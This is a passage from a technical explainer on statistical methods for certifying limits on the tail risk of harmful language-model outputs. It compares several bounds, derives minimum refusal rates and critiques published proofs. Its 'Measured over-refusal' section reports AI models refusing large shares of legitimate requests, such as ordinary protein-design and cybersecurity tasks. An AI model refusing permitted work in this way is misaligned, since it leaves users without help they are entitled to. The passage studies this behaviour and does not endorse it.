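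For the ten ratings, v = 0.3, so the adjusted losses are eight values of 0.3, one of 0.6 and one of 0.8. Their sample variance is 0.0307, so their standard deviation is 0.175. Dividing by 0.2 gives σ̂ = 0.876, and the margin is 1.645 × 0.876/√10 = 0.46. The bound is 1.16, which is useless because ratings cannot exceed 1. With 1,000 prompts in the same proportions, the margin shrinks to 0.043 and the bound is 0.74.

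Ten prompts are too few for any method that makes no assumptions about the ratings. If a fifth of all prompts produced an output rated 1, CVaR_0.8 would be 1, but a random sample of ten prompts would have a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, chance of including none of those prompts.

The argument that λ̂ is safe is the same as for risk-controlling prediction sets, except that the chance of the bound falling too low at the threshold where the true risk equals α is close to δ only when n is large. The bound can dip as λ rises, although the true risk cannot, so step 5 stops at the first crossing and ignores any later dip.

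### Bounding every quantile at once

*Quantile risk control*, an older approach from Snell and colleagues (2022), avoids the normal approximation. It finds an upper limit for every quantile of the loss, with probability at least 1 − δ that all the limits hold at once, then averages the limits using the risk measure's weights. Chen and colleagues compare their bound with two versions of this approach.

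The first uses the *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz* (DKW) inequality, which limits how far the share of sample losses below any value can stray from the true share. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ nowhere by more than

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The operator then replaces the quantile at each level p with the sample quantile at p + ε, or with 1, the worst possible rating, where p + ε exceeds 100 per cent. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.043. In the running example, this treats the worst 4.3 per cent of prompts as rated 1, although no observed rating was above 0.8, and the bound on CVaR_0.8 is 0.79.

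Only one direction of error matters for an upper bound, so we can use the one-sided form of the inequality, which lowers ε to 0.039 and the bound to 0.78. Statisticians studied such bounds for CVaR well before language models. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) describes a 2007 bound by Brown, which requires a continuous distribution, and a tighter 2019 bound by Thomas and Learned-Miller, which requires only independent draws and a known maximum.

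DKW is needlessly loose in the tail because it allows the same error at every quantile, although the true percentiles of a sample's extremes vary much less than those near the middle. Out of 1,000 independent losses from a continuous distribution, the highest lies on average at the 99.9th percentile of the true distribution and very rarely below the 99th. The *Berk-Jones* bound uses this. The true percentile of the i-th smallest of n losses follows a beta distribution with parameters i and n − i + 1, so the operator can compute a separate lower limit on it for each i. Each limit has the same small chance of failing, set low enough that all n hold together with probability 1 − δ. In the example, the method treats less than 1 per cent of prompts as rated 1, and the bound falls to about 0.74.

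Both bounds hold for any sample size, with or without ties. They also hold for all weightings of the quantiles simultaneously, but an operator who has already chosen CVaR_0.8 doesn't need that. Chen and colleagues favor the L-statistic because it applies all of δ to the one risk measure in use, and it was the least conservative of the three in their experiments.

### How far the guarantee reaches

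Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that the method "provides finite-sample guarantees of risk control". This is true of the DKW and Berk-Jones versions, but the theorem for the L-statistic version, which they recommend, is asymptotic. It states that the probability of keeping within the limit is at least 1 − δ as n goes to infinity, and does not give a probability for any particular n.

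The difference is largest when harm is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of prompts draw an output rated 1 and the rest draw outputs rated 0, so that the true CVaR_0.9 is 0.1. A calibration set of 200 prompts contains no harmful output with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 per cent. The estimate, the sample variance and the margin are then all 0, so the L-statistic bound is 0 too. An operator with a limit of 0.09 would therefore accept the threshold in at least 13 per cent of cases, rather than the intended 5 per cent. Changing each rating very slightly, so that no two are equal, would hardly affect this. With 1,000 prompts the failure rate falls to about 7 per cent, so it does approach the intended rate, but slowly.

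The theorem also assumes that the loss has a continuous and strictly increasing distribution, which rules out ties and gaps. Refusals break this assumption by creating ties at 0. At the strictest threshold, every kept set is empty and every loss is 0, and at any useful threshold some prompts still have a loss of exactly 0. Ratings on a five-point scale, or averages over a few raters, produce more ties.

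For CVaR, ties at zero are mostly harmless. If refusals and other zero ratings make up more than a share β of prompts, CVaR_β is the mean loss divided by 1 − β, and the ordinary central limit theorem applies to the mean. A gap between ratings at the β-quantile is a bigger problem. In the 1,000-prompt example, the 800th rating in order is 0.3 and the 801st is 0.6. If a rater had given one of the outputs rated 0.3 a 0.6 instead, the 800th rating, and so v, would rise from 0.3 to 0.6, and the margin would fall from 0.043 to 0.016. A worse rating for one output would therefore lower the bound from 0.74 to 0.72.

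There is a plainer problem in the formula for σ̂² that the February 2025 preprint gives for distortion measures in general. It appears as an integral over the ratings and then as a supposedly equivalent sum over ranks:

σ̂² = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j ψ′(i/n) ψ′(j/n) ( min(i, j)/n − ij/n² ),

where ψ′(p) is the weight on quantile p. The sum contains no ratings, so it gives the same margin whether the outputs were nearly all harmless or spread over the whole scale. Turning the integral into a sum should multiply each term by two gaps between neighbouring sorted ratings, r_(i+1) − r_(i) and r_(j+1) − r_(j). The printed version has 1/n in place of each gap, which is right only if the ratings are evenly spaced from 0 to 1.

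The preprint's algorithm refers to this sum. For the 1,000-prompt example it gives a margin of 0.012 instead of 0.043, a width that on a normal curve corresponds to roughly 68 per cent confidence, not 95. With ratings bunched more closely than the even spacing, the error would go the other way and cause needless refusals. The separate CVaR formula used above does contain the ratings and is unaffected, so an operator who wants a CVaR limit should code that one. (The division by √n is missing from the bound in the preprint's text but present in its algorithm.)

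### Counting future outputs in bins

Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, seek a bound that holds in finite samples and is about as tight as the L-statistic's. They sort the n calibration losses and use them as the edges of n + 1 bins covering the range from 0 to 1. Then they ask how the losses of the next m prompts will be distributed among the bins.

With no ties, every possible set of bin counts is equally likely. When n = 2 and m = 2, sorting the two calibration losses (C) and two future losses (F) gives one of six orders: CCFF, CFCF, CFFC, FCCF, FCFC or FFCC. All four losses come from the same distribution, so each order has probability 1/6. Each order also corresponds to exactly one set of counts. CCFF means that both future losses are in the top bin, and FCFC means that one is in the bottom bin and one in the middle. In general, there are (m +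 n)!/(m! n!) equally likely sets of counts.

The probability that two future losses both land in the top bin is 1/6. It would be 1/9 if the three bins were fixed and equal in size, but they are not fixed. A future loss in the top bin is evidence that the bin is wide, which makes the next one more likely to land there too.

To bound the tail risk, Shi and colleagues calculate it for each possible set of counts, assuming that every future loss sits at the upper edge of its bin. The bound is the 1 − δ quantile of these values. Because there are too many sets to list, they draw a random sample. With m = 1 and the mean as the risk, averaging over the sets instead of taking a quantile gives the conformal risk control rule.

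For finite m the bound concerns the next m outputs. As m grows, it becomes a bound on the risk over all future prompts, and the bin counts become random shares that sum to 1. In the 1,000-prompt example this limiting bound on CVaR_0.8 is about 0.72, lower than any of the others. (The paper's formula for the limit has a slip that matters in practice: it uses the lower edge of each bin, where the reasoning requires the upper edge.)

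However, the proof has a gap. The bin counts are uniform only on average over all the calibration sets an operator might draw. Once the calibration losses are known, the bins are fixed and the counts follow a multinomial distribution with unknown probabilities. If both calibration losses in the small example happen to be very low, the top bin is wide and both future losses will probably land in it, whereas uniform counts would give that outcome a chance of only 1/6. The proof computes its quantile from one set of calibration losses but still treats the counts as uniform. *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* uses a closely related construction and acknowledges that the corresponding random levels "remain dependent on the calibration sample". Its software draws them independently of the sample, but the paper treats the difference as a numerical approximation.

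A second gap is in the choice of λ. Shi and colleagues reuse an argument from Bates and colleagues that requires a fixed threshold at which the risk reaches α. For a finite batch, that threshold depends on which outputs the batch contains. This gap disappears in the limit of large m, but the first gap remains.

The two gaps leave the bound unproven but don't show that it is wrong. For the mean, the limiting bound is correct. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) conjectured that a bound of this type holds for every bounded distribution, sample size and confidence level. Gaffke had done similar work in 2005, and *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables* (Vlassis and Thomas, 2026) proved his conjecture. For harm ratings, the bound uses n + 1 random weights, drawn uniformly from all sets of weights that sum to 1. Each calibration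 rating gets one weight, and an imaginary output rated 1 gets the last. The 1 − δ quantile of the weighted mean, over repeated draws of the weights, is a valid upper bound on the true mean for every n.

Shi and colleagues also report that the L-statistic method fell short of its stated confidence level with 200 calibration cases. Their description of the method repeats the variance sum that omits the ratings. If their code follows that description, the formula may have contributed to the shortfall along with the small sample.

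### Turning a tail limit into a mean limit

The theorem of Vlassis and Thomas covers means, not CVaR. However, CVaR_β is the minimum over t of t + E[max(r − t, 0)]/(1 − β), so any fixed t gives an upper bound on the true CVaR. The expectation in this bound is the mean of a loss that still rises with λ, so all the methods for means apply to it.

*Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) uses this to extend conformal risk control to CVaR. It replaces each loss with t + max(r − t, 0)/(1 − β) and applies the usual rule to the new losses. With β = 0.8 and t = 0.3, every output rated 0.3 or less counts as 0.3, the one rated 0.6 counts as 1.8 and the one rated 0.8 counts as 2.8. The ten new losses average 0.7, which is also the mean of the two worst ratings. The next prompt could add at most 3.8, so the rule compares α with (7 + 3.8)/11 = 0.98. For 1,000 prompts in the same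 proportions, it compares α with 0.703.

That is well below the other bounds because the guarantee is weaker. As with conformal risk control for the mean, there is no δ, and the limit applies to the tail of future losses pooled over all possible calibration sets. In exchange, the result holds for every n and requires only exchangeability, not a continuous distribution.

An operator who wants the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ can keep t fixed and put an upper confidence bound on the mean of max(r − t, 0) instead. With the bound of Vlassis and Thomas, the 1,000-prompt example gives 0.75 for t = 0.3 and 0.72 for t = 0.6. A poor choice of t keeps the guarantee valid but makes the limit looser. At t = 0, the estimate is 1.08 even before any margin is added.

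The operator may not try many values of t on the calibration set and keep the one with the lowest bound, since that would favour a value that looked good by chance. Yeh and colleagues recommend choosing the t that allows the most permissive threshold on separate data, such as the training set.

The table compares the bounds that use δ = 0.05 on two calibration sets: the 1,000 prompts of the running example, and 200 prompts in which the raters found no harm.

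| Bound | CVaR_0.8, 1,000 prompts (estimate 0.70) | CVaR_0.9, 200 prompts with no harm | Status of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-statistic | 0.74 | 0 | Holds as n goes to infinity |
| DKW, two-sided | 0.79 | 0.96 | Proved for every n |
| Berk-Jones | about 0.74 | about 0.3 | Proved for every n |
| Occupancy, large m | 0.72 | 0.15 | Proof for CVaR has a gap |
| Fixed t with the Vlassis-Thomas bound | 0.72 (t = 0.6) | 0.15 (t = 0) | Proved for every n if t is set beforehand |

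The methods differ far more in the second column of figures than in the first. An L-statistic bound of 0 after 200 harmless prompts is too optimistic, and a DKW bound of 0.96 would block nearly any release. The value of 0.15 matches the exact binomial test when harm is yes or no. In that case, the true share of harmful prompts could be as high as 1.5 per cent, and dividing that by 0.1 gives 0.15. A fixed t therefore looks like the best choice for an operator with a few hundred rated prompts, although Chen and colleagues did not test it.

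### Sampling until an output passes

In deployment, generating a full set of candidates for every prompt wastes computation if the operator releases only one. Chen and colleagues suggest instead sampling responses one at a time and releasing the first whose machine score is below λ̂. They justify this on the grounds that the operator may choose any member of the kept set.

That freedom covers only outputs in the kept set, and the calibration sets were finite and filtered. The researchers generated 40 responses per prompt and kept at most 32. They dropped any response with a perplexity of 2.61 or more and any that overlapped too much in wording with a candidate already chosen. The perplexity cutoff was the median over all responses, so it alone removed about half of them. In deployment, the first response to pass the threshold may be one the filters would have discarded, and the calibration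 losses contain no information about the ratings of such responses.

Unlimited sampling causes a larger problem. When no calibration candidate passes the threshold, the prompt counts as a refusal with a loss of 0. A system that samples until something passes never refuses, as long as each new response has some chance of passing. Suppose that 10 per cent of prompts are difficult, meaning that each response has only a 1 per cent chance of scoring below λ̂, and that every response that does so is an implicit insult rated 0.9. All other prompts get harmless answers. With 32 candidates per prompt, about 72 per cent of the difficult prompts count as refusals, so CVaR_0.9 in calibration is about 0.25. In deployment, every difficult prompt eventually gets an insult, and CVaR_0.9 is 0.9.

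The proof therefore requires a cap on sampling. It holds if the operator applies the same filters in the same order as in calibration, stops after the same number of attempts, and abstains if nothing has passed. The operator can still release the first candidate that passes both the filters and the threshold, so most of the saving remains.

The operator can also calibrate the deployed procedure itself by having people rate the first response that passes at each threshold. This removes the mismatch and the excess caution that comes from using the worst rating. But raising λ can then replace a later, worse response with an earlier, milder one, so the loss is no longer monotone in λ. The operator would therefore have to test thresholds in a fixed order, as in Learn then Test, using a tail bound that is valid at each threshold separately.

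## How often must the system refuse or resample?

None of these guarantees limits how often the system refuses. But an operator can find the lowest possible refusal rate before choosing a threshold, because that rate depends mainly on how harmful the unfiltered outputs are.

### The refusal floor

Suppose the model gives one fixed output per prompt, so the system can only release it or refuse. Let μ be the mean loss if the system released every output, and M the largest loss an output can cause. The operator wants the mean loss among released outputs to be at most α, where α < μ.

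If the system answers a share p of prompts, those prompts contribute at most αp to μ. The outputs it withholds account for the rest, which is at most M(1 − p). So μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p), and rearranging gives

share refused ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α).

Kotte proves that this floor applies to every rule for choosing what to release, even one that uses the human ratings themselves, so a better score or a larger calibration set can't get below it.

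With μ = 0.24, α = 0.10 and M = 1, the floor is 0.14/0.90, or 15.6 per cent. If 240 of 1,000 prompts produce outputs rated 1 and the rest produce outputs rated 0, refusing 156 of the harmful outputs leaves 84 among 844 answers, just under 10 per cent.

If no output can be worse than 0.5, the minimum refusal rate rises to 0.14/0.40, or 35 per cent. A milder worst case requires more refusals because the mean is still 0.24 and each refusal removes at most half as much harm.

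The operator can only estimate μ. If 1,000 rated outputs average 0.24, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95 per cent confidence that μ is at least 0.201, and therefore that the floor is at least 11.3 per cent.

For a limit over all prompts, with refusals counted as 0, the same argument gives a lower floor of (μ − α)/M, which is 14 and 28 per cent in the two cases above. Both floors are zero if μ is below α. That will often be true for a limit on mean toxicity, since most outputs are harmless. The floor therefore matters more for strict limits and for limits on the tail.

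A limit on a quantile also sets a minimum refusal rate. VaR_β ≤ α allows at most a share 1 − β of losses to exceed α. If a share q of unfiltered outputs have losses above α, the system must refuse at least q − (1 − β) of prompts when the limit applies to all prompts, and at least (q − (1 − β))/β when it applies only to answers. With q = 0.12 and β = 0.95, these minimums are 7 and 7.4 per cent.

If harm is yes or no and a share q of outputs is harmful, the system must refuse at least a share q − α(1 − β) of all prompts to keep CVaR_β over those prompts at or below α. With q = 0.12 and a limit of 0.25 on CVaR_0.9, that is 9.5 per cent.

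### Why real systems refuse more

The system can reach the floor for mean harm among answers only if enough outputs have the maximum rating. Kotte gives an example with μ = 0.5 and α = 0.25. If half the outputs are rated 1 and half 0, a system with a perfect ranking needs to refuse only a third of prompts, which is the floor. If the ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the system has to refuse the worst half even with a perfect ranking, because refusing an output rated 0.6 removes less harm than refusing one rated 1.

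A poor ranking can add far more refusals than that. A common measure of ranking quality is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful output scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. In the table, each output is either harmful or harmless, 24 per cent are harmful, and the harmful share rises in a straight line from the lowest machine scores to the highest. The refusal rates ignore sampling error.

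| Harmful share, lowest to highest score | AUROC | Refusals for a 10% limit among answers | Refusals for a 10% limit over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | 1.00 | 15.6% | 14% |
| 0% to 48% | 0.72 | 58% | 35% |
| 4% to 44% | 0.68 | 70% | 39% |
| 8% to 40% | 0.65 | 88% | 42% |
| 12% to 36% | 0.61 | 100% | 46% |
| 24% throughout | 0.50 | 100% | 58% |

In the last row the score is useless, so 24 per cent of the answers are harmful whatever the threshold. The system can meet a 10 per cent limit on harm among answers only by giving none, which satisfies the guarantee trivially. This can also happen when the score is informative. At an AUROC of 0.61, even the lowest-scoring outputs are harmful 12 per cent of the time, which is above the limit.

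The limit over all prompts is easier to meet. With a useless score, the system can do so by refusing 58 per cent of prompts at random.

### How many settings pass?

Kotte tested how often a threshold could be certified across 716 configurations. These combined six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, eight datasets, up to six confidence scores, and error limits of 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent. The tasks were extracting names from text, filling in structured records, answering factual questions and taking multiple-choice tests. The losses were therefore task errors, not disutility ratings, so the counts don't show how often an operator could meet a toxicity limit.

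Kotte tried Hoeffding's bound, Bernstein's bound and a betting bound on each configuration, with δ = 0.1. Bernstein's bound has a smaller margin when the losses vary little.

| Bound | Configurations certified, of 716 | Prompts refused where all three succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 | 7.6% |
| Bernstein | 72 | 6.9% |
| Betting | 80 | 6.2% |

Switching from the Hoeffding bound to the betting bound certified over 50 per cent more configurations, but 636 still failed, most with a mean error well above the limit. When extracting names from news articles, the 3-billion-parameter model had a mean error of 0.42 and the 72-billion-parameter model 0.24. With a 10 per cent error limit, the minimum abstention rate therefore fell from 35.6 per cent for the smaller model to 15.6 per cent for the larger. On the hardest question-answering dataset, even the largest model had a minimum abstention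 rate of 67 per cent.

Weak scores made the problem worse: averaged across models, AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.82 depending on the score and dataset. Kotte also combined the scores, but this raised AUROC by only 0.004 on average and did not certify any configurations beyond those already certified with a single score.

The choice of bound mattered most when ratings were scarce. With a tenth of the data used for calibration, the betting bound certified 4.2 per cent of configurations, compared with 1.9 per cent for Bernstein and 1.1 per cent for Hoeffding. The order changed at looser limits. With a 30 per cent limit, Hoeffding certified 42 of 179 configurations, betting 41 and Bernstein 35. Bernstein's margin includes an extra term that doesn't depend on the variance, and when errors are common this term outweighs the reduction in the margin from using the variance.

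Kotte also tried the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound, a standard choice in Learn then Test, and it certified 94 configurations at the strict limits, including all 80 that betting did. The paper leaves it out of the main comparison because it runs closer to the allowed failure rate. Over five random splits of the data, 6 of its 479 certified thresholds broke the limit on test data, compared with 1 of 409 for betting. Both are far below the permitted 10 per cent, so an operator who wants fewer refusals has little reason to avoid it. (These tests drew calibration and test prompts from the same dataset, and the limits usually failed when Kotte changed the dataset.)

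### Drawing another response

A system that can resample may be able to refuse less often than the floor for a single output, but only if responses to the same prompt differ in harm. If 24 per cent of prompts produce a harmful response every time, resampling leaves the floor at 15.6 per cent. More generally, the operator can compute the floor from the least harmful response available for each prompt instead of the first one.

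Resampling costs computing time. For a prompt x, let a(x) be the probability that a response scores below λ̂. If the draws are independent, the system needs 1/a(x) of them on average before one passes. Chen and colleagues therefore give the expected cost as

mean draws per prompt = average over prompts of 1/a(x).

Averaging acceptance rates across prompts before converting them to draws underestimates how often the system must resample. Suppose the system accepts 90 per cent of draws on half the prompts and 10 per cent on the other half. The easy prompts need 1.1 draws on average and the difficult ones need 10, so the mean is 5.6 draws per prompt. The average acceptance rate of 50 per cent would imply only two.

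A few very difficult prompts can account for most of the draws. If one prompt in a hundred yields an acceptable response only once in a thousand draws, it adds ten draws to the average. A prompt that never yields an acceptable response makes the average infinite. Chen and colleagues note that the number of draws could also grow without bound as α approaches 0 if the system may not abstain.

This makes it hard to estimate how much sampling is needed. The researchers suggest sampling responses to a separate set of prompts and using the observed acceptance rate for each. But if the system accepts 1 per cent of responses to a prompt, there is a 67 per cent chance that it will accept none in a sample of 40. The formula would then divide by zero, and dropping the prompt would exclude one that needs 100 draws on average.

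A cap on the number of draws keeps the cost finite but brings back refusals. With a cap of K, the system refuses prompt x with probability (1 − a(x))^K and uses (1 − (1 − a(x))^K)/a(x) draws on average. For the same mix of easy and difficult prompts:

| Cap on draws | Mean draws per prompt | All prompts refused | Difficult prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 2.6 | 30% | 59% |
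| 10 | 3.8 | 17% | 35% |
| 32 | 5.4 | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| None | 5.6 | 0% | 0% |

With a cap of five or more, nearly all refusals occur on the difficult prompts. Some of these prompts may ask for abuse, but others may resemble the one from the historian with the propaganda leaflet, where every legitimate answer contains words that the classifier scores as toxic.

The table holds λ̂ fixed, which makes the higher caps look better than they are. If the operator calibrates on the worst rating among the candidates, a higher cap requires a stricter threshold, so each draw is less likely to pass.

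### Putting a price on refusal

All these calculations treat a refusal as harmless. Suppose a refusal has disutility c, on the same scale as the human ratings. The system should then release an output if the average human rating of outputs with the same machine score is below c. If c = 0, it should refuse whenever the expected harm is above zero, which in practice is nearly always.

A higher cost c raises the threshold. In the row of the first table where the harmful share rises from 4 to 44 per cent, the system is justified in releasing the 15 per cent of outputs with the lowest scores when c = 0.1, and the lowest-scoring 40 per cent when c = 0.2.

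An operator can also work backwards from a threshold to how bad a refusal is relative to a harmful answer. In that row, the system releases 30 per cent of outputs under the 10 per cent limit on harm among answers, and the riskiest of these has a 16 per cent chance of being harmful. An operator who thinks this threshold is right is treating a refusal as 16 per cent as bad as a harmful answer.

The loss from a refusal divided by the loss from an error should set the cutoff for this borderline output, and the average harm among answers will then be lower than that ratio. Kotte instead applies the ratio to the average, by recommending that α be set equal to it. But if mean harm among the answers is exactly c, answering is as bad on average as refusing, so the system does no better than one that refuses everything. In the example, c = 0.16 would give α = 0.16 and release 60 per cent of outputs,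 for a total loss of 0.16 per prompt. Releasing 30 per cent gives a loss of 0.142.

Some tests of factual accuracy now have a stated penalty for wrong answers. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) describes a scheme in which a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), so that answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is at least t. The penalty is 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

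Stating the threshold in the prompt doesn't reliably make a model follow it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4o abstained on 47 per cent of items at a 10 per cent threshold, when it should have answered every item it had at least a 10 per cent chance of getting right. This favours applying the cutoff outside the model, although the paper also cites work in which models trained for a specific penalty beat an external threshold when the penalty was high.

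Making the same comparison during generation can save computation. The rule in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) stops a response as soon as the expected reward from continuing falls below the value of the fallback.

An operator could penalize refusals by setting the loss L_i(λ) to c instead of 0 when the system refuses. The loss would then fall when a higher threshold releases a harmless output and rise when it releases a harmful one. Because the loss would no longer be monotone, the operator would need Learn then Test. Refusing everything would have a risk of c, so if α is below c, there might be no acceptable threshold.

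A simpler option is to keep the limit on harm and track refusals separately. The calibration set includes human ratings for outputs that λ̂ would block, so the operator can count how many of those were harmless without paying for more ratings. To find out how many would have been useful, the operator needs to ask the raters a second question.

Users lose less from a refusal when a fallback model can answer instead. When safety classifiers block a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a less capable Claude model usually answers. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, get no answer from either model, according to Anthropic's help pages. An operator calibrating a system like this can't assume that a blocked request causes zero harm, because the fallback model's answer may also be harmful.

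### Measured over-refusal

Deployed systems refuse some kinds of harmless requests far more often than others. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively and reports that they trigger in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate text-based environments, Fable 5 refused 80 per cent of the items. Claude Opus 5 refused 64 per cent, although Anthropic had reported in July 2026 that its over-refusal rate was among the lowest of any recent model.

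Nearly all the refusals in *GlobeBench* came from restrictions on cybersecurity content. Few of the items were likely to be real attempts at an attack, so most of these refusals were probably false alarms. The newer Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each refused about 41 per cent.

Refusals can also depend on the persona a model is given. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) prompted models with sociodemographic personas, and Gemma 2 9B wrongly refused 13 per cent of requests in a task about offensiveness. Newer Llama and Qwen models had lower rates than their predecessors, but newer Gemma models had higher ones.

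*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison. It contains 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in the target: an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, or one from a tightly regulated pathogen or toxin. The researchers ran each version five times on 19 models in May 2026. Overall, the models refused 20 per cent of the requests about ordinary human proteins. Several refused none, while GPT-5.5 refused 58 per cent, Claude Opus 4.7 77 per cent and Kimi K2.6 92 per cent.

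Stricter filtering sometimes catches more misuse. On cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. *RefusalBench*, by contrast, found that refusals of the ordinary-protein requests rose from 33 per cent with Claude Opus 4.5 to 77 per cent with Opus 4.7, while refusals in the riskiest category stayed at 100 per cent.

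Even the 100 per cent refusal rate in the riskiest category is not clearly a success, since those requests had a legitimate research purpose. Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote 15 further requests that any well-aligned model should refuse. Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 each refused them in all 75 trials, although Grok had refused only 3 per cent of the ordinary-protein requests.

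## Did the tail limits hold when they were tested?

In Chen and colleagues' toxicity experiment, all three of their bounds kept the mean tail risk on new prompts within the limit. But the ratings came from a classifier rather than people, and in a later test with much smaller calibration sets, the L-statistic bound missed its stated confidence level.

### The toxicity experiment

The researchers drew 10,000 prompts at random from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings taken from web text. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, wrote 40 continuations for each prompt. The filters for quality and overlap left at most 32 candidates per prompt.

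Every candidate got two scores, a "human" rating from the standard version of Detoxify and a machine score from a retrained copy. To make the copies' scores differ from the original's, the researchers trained three copies further on only the most and least toxic comments in the Jigsaw dataset. The copies trained on the most extreme 15, 30 and 70 per cent of comments had rank correlations with the original of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78 respectively. The retrained scores bunched near zero and had a thinner upper tail than the original's, so a text that the original rated as quite toxic could have a low machine score.

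The researchers used 60 per cent of the prompts to choose the threshold and the other 40 per cent to test it. They set δ to 0.05 and tried limits on CVaR and VaR at β = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

To find a sensible range for α, they removed the worst cases and measured the tail risk (CVaR) of the rest. It was about 0.81 with the worst 1 per cent removed, about 0.36 with 10 per cent removed, and about 0.14 with 20 per cent removed. They chose five limits from 0.15 to 0.35. Even with a perfect machine score, meeting those limits would therefore have meant blocking a good deal of what this model wrote.

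The paper shows realised risk and sampling cost as curves, without a table of values, so the results are best read as an ordering:

| | L-statistic | Berk-Jones | DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CVaR on test prompts | Within the limit, closest to it | Within the limit | Within the limit, furthest below it |
| Sampling cost | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
| Gap below the limit as β rises | Nearly constant | Widens | Widens |
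| Repeats of the experiment | 15 | 3 | 15 |

The order was the same for all three machine scores. Berk-Jones had only three repeats because its critical value takes so long to compute.

DKW does worse further into the tail because it assigns the worst possible rating to the same share of prompts at every β. With 6,000 calibration prompts, ε is 0.0175, so that share is the worst 1.75 per cent of prompts, which make up 3.5 per cent of the tail at β = 0.5 but 17.5 per cent at β = 0.9. If the worst possible rating is 1, the bound on CVaR_0.9 can't fall below 0.175 even when every observed loss is zero, so a limit of 0.15 would force the system to refuse everything. Berk-Jones assigns the worst rating to only about 0.1 per cent of prompts.

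For VaR, the L-statistic method estimates its margin with the bootstrap, which recomputes the quantile on many random resamples of the calibration data. The realised VaR was almost exactly at the limit.

Less sampling was needed as the rank correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.78, at every β and for both risk measures. This is expected, since a poorer ranking forces a stricter threshold.

The experiment probably understates how much a bad score can worsen results, because the copy with a correlation of 0.57 still recognised toxic text fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.97 for the original. The three copies also differ in what they were trained on, not just in their correlation with the original, so the trend doesn't show how much results would worsen per point of correlation lost with another classifier.

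### Averages and failure rates

The guarantee is that at most 5 per cent of calibration samples will yield an unsafe threshold. Chen and colleagues report the mean realised risk over the repeats, with a band of one standard error, rather than how often the threshold was unsafe. A good method must keep the mean below the limit, but that is far from enough to show that the guarantee holds. In the 199-prompt example of conformal risk control, the mean risk was exactly at the limit, yet 46 per cent of operators were over it.

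The difference could matter because the preprint's algorithm refers to the general variance sum that leaves out the ratings. Suppose harm is yes or no, n is 6,000, β is 0.9 and α is 0.25. The bound then needs a margin of about 0.033, but the printed sum gives 0.004. Mean risk would still be slightly below the limit, but about 43 per cent of thresholds would break it. We can't rule this out from the reported averages, or tell from them whether the researchers' code used this sum or the correct formula for CVaR.

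Fifteen repeats would also have been too few to measure the failure rate. If all 15 had been independent and stayed within the limit, they would have ruled out only failure rates above 18 per cent. For the three Berk-Jones repeats, that figure is 63 per cent. The repeats reused the same 10,000 prompts, so they provide less information than fresh samples would.

The VaR result is the hardest to interpret. Chen and colleagues take the close match as a sign that the method isn't conservative. But a method that fails only 5 per cent of the time should land slightly below the limit on average, while one that lands right on it on average will fail about half the time. With 6,000 prompts, the proper gap may be only about 0.02, so an "extremely close" match could come from either kind of method.

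Given the close match, the researchers probably measured realised risk by taking the worst rating in each kept set, since a single released response would usually be milder. If so, a user who receives one response per prompt would face less harm than the curves indicate.

### A classifier in place of people

The misalignment in the experiments was between two versions of the same classifier, although the abstract describes the experiments as addressing "human-machine misalignment". Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and call the benchmark semi-synthetic. They chose it because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect.

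The substitution is reasonable for testing the statistics, because the theorems don't depend on where r comes from and any score can stand in for the human rating. A simulated rater also lets the researchers set the amount of disagreement, which would be very hard to do with people. The experiment shows that the procedure can keep average tail risk on one score within a limit while filtering on another score that ranks outputs quite differently.

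The experiment doesn't show how well Detoxify agrees with people, or how many refusals a limit on real human ratings would require. The calibrated limit applies to Detoxify's scores. If people find an output vile but Detoxify scores it 0.05, the output counts as nearly harmless in both calibration and testing, and the experiment would still succeed.

The simulated disagreement is also probably easier to handle than real disagreement between a person and a classifier. Both scores come from the same model and the same family of training data, so they are likely to miss the same things, such as implicit hate speech with no rude words, which a person may rate differently. The researchers also had Detoxify score each continuation without its prompt. A continuation like "and they all deserved it" is innocuous alone, but a person who had read the start of the sentence might rate it very differently.

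Detoxify also gives the same text the same score every time, whereas people disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier ratings. Its scores are finely graded, so the experiment didn't test the ties and gaps that coarser human ratings would produce.

The method also needs a rating for every candidate in the calibration set, so 6,000 prompts would take 60,000 ratings with ten candidates each, or 192,000 with the full 32. Detoxify can produce these quickly, but few operators could pay people to do it. An operator with human raters is more likely to have a few hundred prompts, and the L-statistic's large-sample guarantee is least reliable at that size.

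### Tests with 200 calibration cases

Shi and colleagues tested sets of that size when they evaluated their occupancy method. Their three tasks were outlining polyps in 798 medical images, listing the objects in 2,000 photographs, and recognising which of 28 emotions appear in each of 5,427 Reddit comments. None of these tasks involved generating text.

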